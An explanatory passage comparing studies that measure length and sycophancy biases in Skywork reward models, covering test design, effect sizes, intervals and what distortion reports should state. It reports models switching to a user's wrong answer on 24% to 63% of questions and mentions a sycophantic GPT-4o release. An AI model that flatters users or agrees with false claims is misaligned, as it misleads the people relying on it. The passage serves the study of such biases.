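Nadaf and Bharadwaj et al. both tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The closest model in *One Bias After Another* is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The v0.2 model belongs to Skywork's first series and was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, while the V2 series was trained on 26 million. If a report called either one "Skywork 8B", readers might compare results from different models as if they came from the same one.

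Averaging and sample size can explain the conflicting results on length for the shared checkpoint, Skywork v0.2. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models favoured the longer version in an average of 60.1% of pairs. Skywork v0.2 could still have favoured the shorter version more often if the other three averaged above about 63.5%. Nadaf used only three pairs, and a model that favours the longer version 60% of the time has a 35% chance of favouring the shorter version in at least two of three random pairs. Nadaf's effect size of −1.13 has a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +1.4, so it is compatible with a preference in either direction.

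The results in *One Bias After Another* also differ because the tests measure different things. This is clearest when the reward model stays the same. The table gives four results from the paper for Skywork-Llama-8B.

| Test | Result | What it suggests about length |
|---|---|---|
| All RewardBench 2 answers pooled | Correlation with score of +0.27 | Preference for longer answers |
| 64 answers to the same general prompt | Correlation of +0.13 | Weaker preference for longer answers |
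| 64 answers to the same maths problem | Correlation of +0.02 | Almost no preference |
| Correct maths solution made longer | Accuracy falls from 75.2% to 67.7% | Penalty for longer answers |

RewardBench 2 mixes prompts and doesn't control for quality, so its correlation may partly reflect better answers being longer. The last test controls for correctness but covers only school maths. A report with a single entry for "length bias" could give this model a positive or negative value, depending on which test its author chose.

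The three studies also define sycophancy differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers more agreeable by validating the user's view or copying the user's language, which needn't make an answer wrong. People preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, so a reward model that preferred it equally often would look undistorted by comparison with them.

*One Bias After Another* tests agreement with the user only when the user is wrong. It includes only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 24% to 63% of questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's average was 31%, but its rate ranged from 11.7% on one set of general-knowledge questions to 51.0% on maths, so the average depends heavily on the mix of questions.

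Nadaf's probes also have the user make a false claim, and both Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM scored the correction higher in the two pairs tested. A model that favoured the user 31% of the time would still favour the correction in both pairs 48% of the time, so this is hardly a contradiction. Running all three sets of probes on both Skywork models would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

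### Why developers still need summaries

A summary is useful when a developer runs the same test on several models. If GPT-4o's rewriting adds the same polish to every longer answer, that flaw may affect two reward models about equally. The difference between their results can then be more reliable than either result alone, provided the models' scores are on a common scale.

Monitoring also requires a few numbers to track. Nadaf proposes running a fixed set of probes at regular intervals while a reward model trains, with an alarm if the distortion index passes a threshold or the model starts to reward an attribute it previously penalised. False alarms are again a problem, because thirty independent checks at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Successive checks on the same model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but with only two pairs per attribute,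 a switch from penalty to reward would still be very weak evidence of a real change.

Published summaries also make it easier to hold developers to account, because outsiders can repeat the tests. Many developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, training data and test results. Fixed headings let readers see what a developer left out. A required entry for sycophancy, for example, would have been blank when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

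### What a report should state

The table lists the minimum information a reader needs to interpret a distortion report, with entries for the length result from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their study is a good test because it documents its methods in more detail than most reports would.

| Entry | What the study gives for length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and version | Exact names of four models, but only their average result | Partly |
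| Reference standard and population | Majority of three paid participants, from the US and UK and fluent in English | Yes |
| Prompts | 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena | Yes |
| Source of answers | GPT-4o, which also wrote both rewrites | Yes |
| Effect with an interval | Models favour the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, with no interval | Partly |
| Human baseline with an interval | People favour it in 33.7%, with no interval | Partly |
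| Agreement between people | 71.9%, after removing ties and three-way splits | Yes |
| Attributes tested and untested | Five tested, with no list of those left out | Partly |
| Test under optimisation | None | No |

The study gives intervals only for the changes after retraining, but a reader can estimate the missing ones. Removing ties and split votes left 89 of the 100 pairs, and 33.7% is 30 out of 89. If we treat the four reward models as one, the 95% margin for both figures is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. People's true rate could be from 24% to 44%, and the models' from 50% to 70%. The finding that these reward models favour length more than people do is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that they favour longer answers over shorter ones at all.

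Bharadwaj and colleagues have released their code and data, so it should be possible to calculate separate results for each reward model. Testing the models under optimisation would take a new experiment. Each of the four models could score 16 answers to every prompt, and people could judge whether the top-scoring answers were too long.
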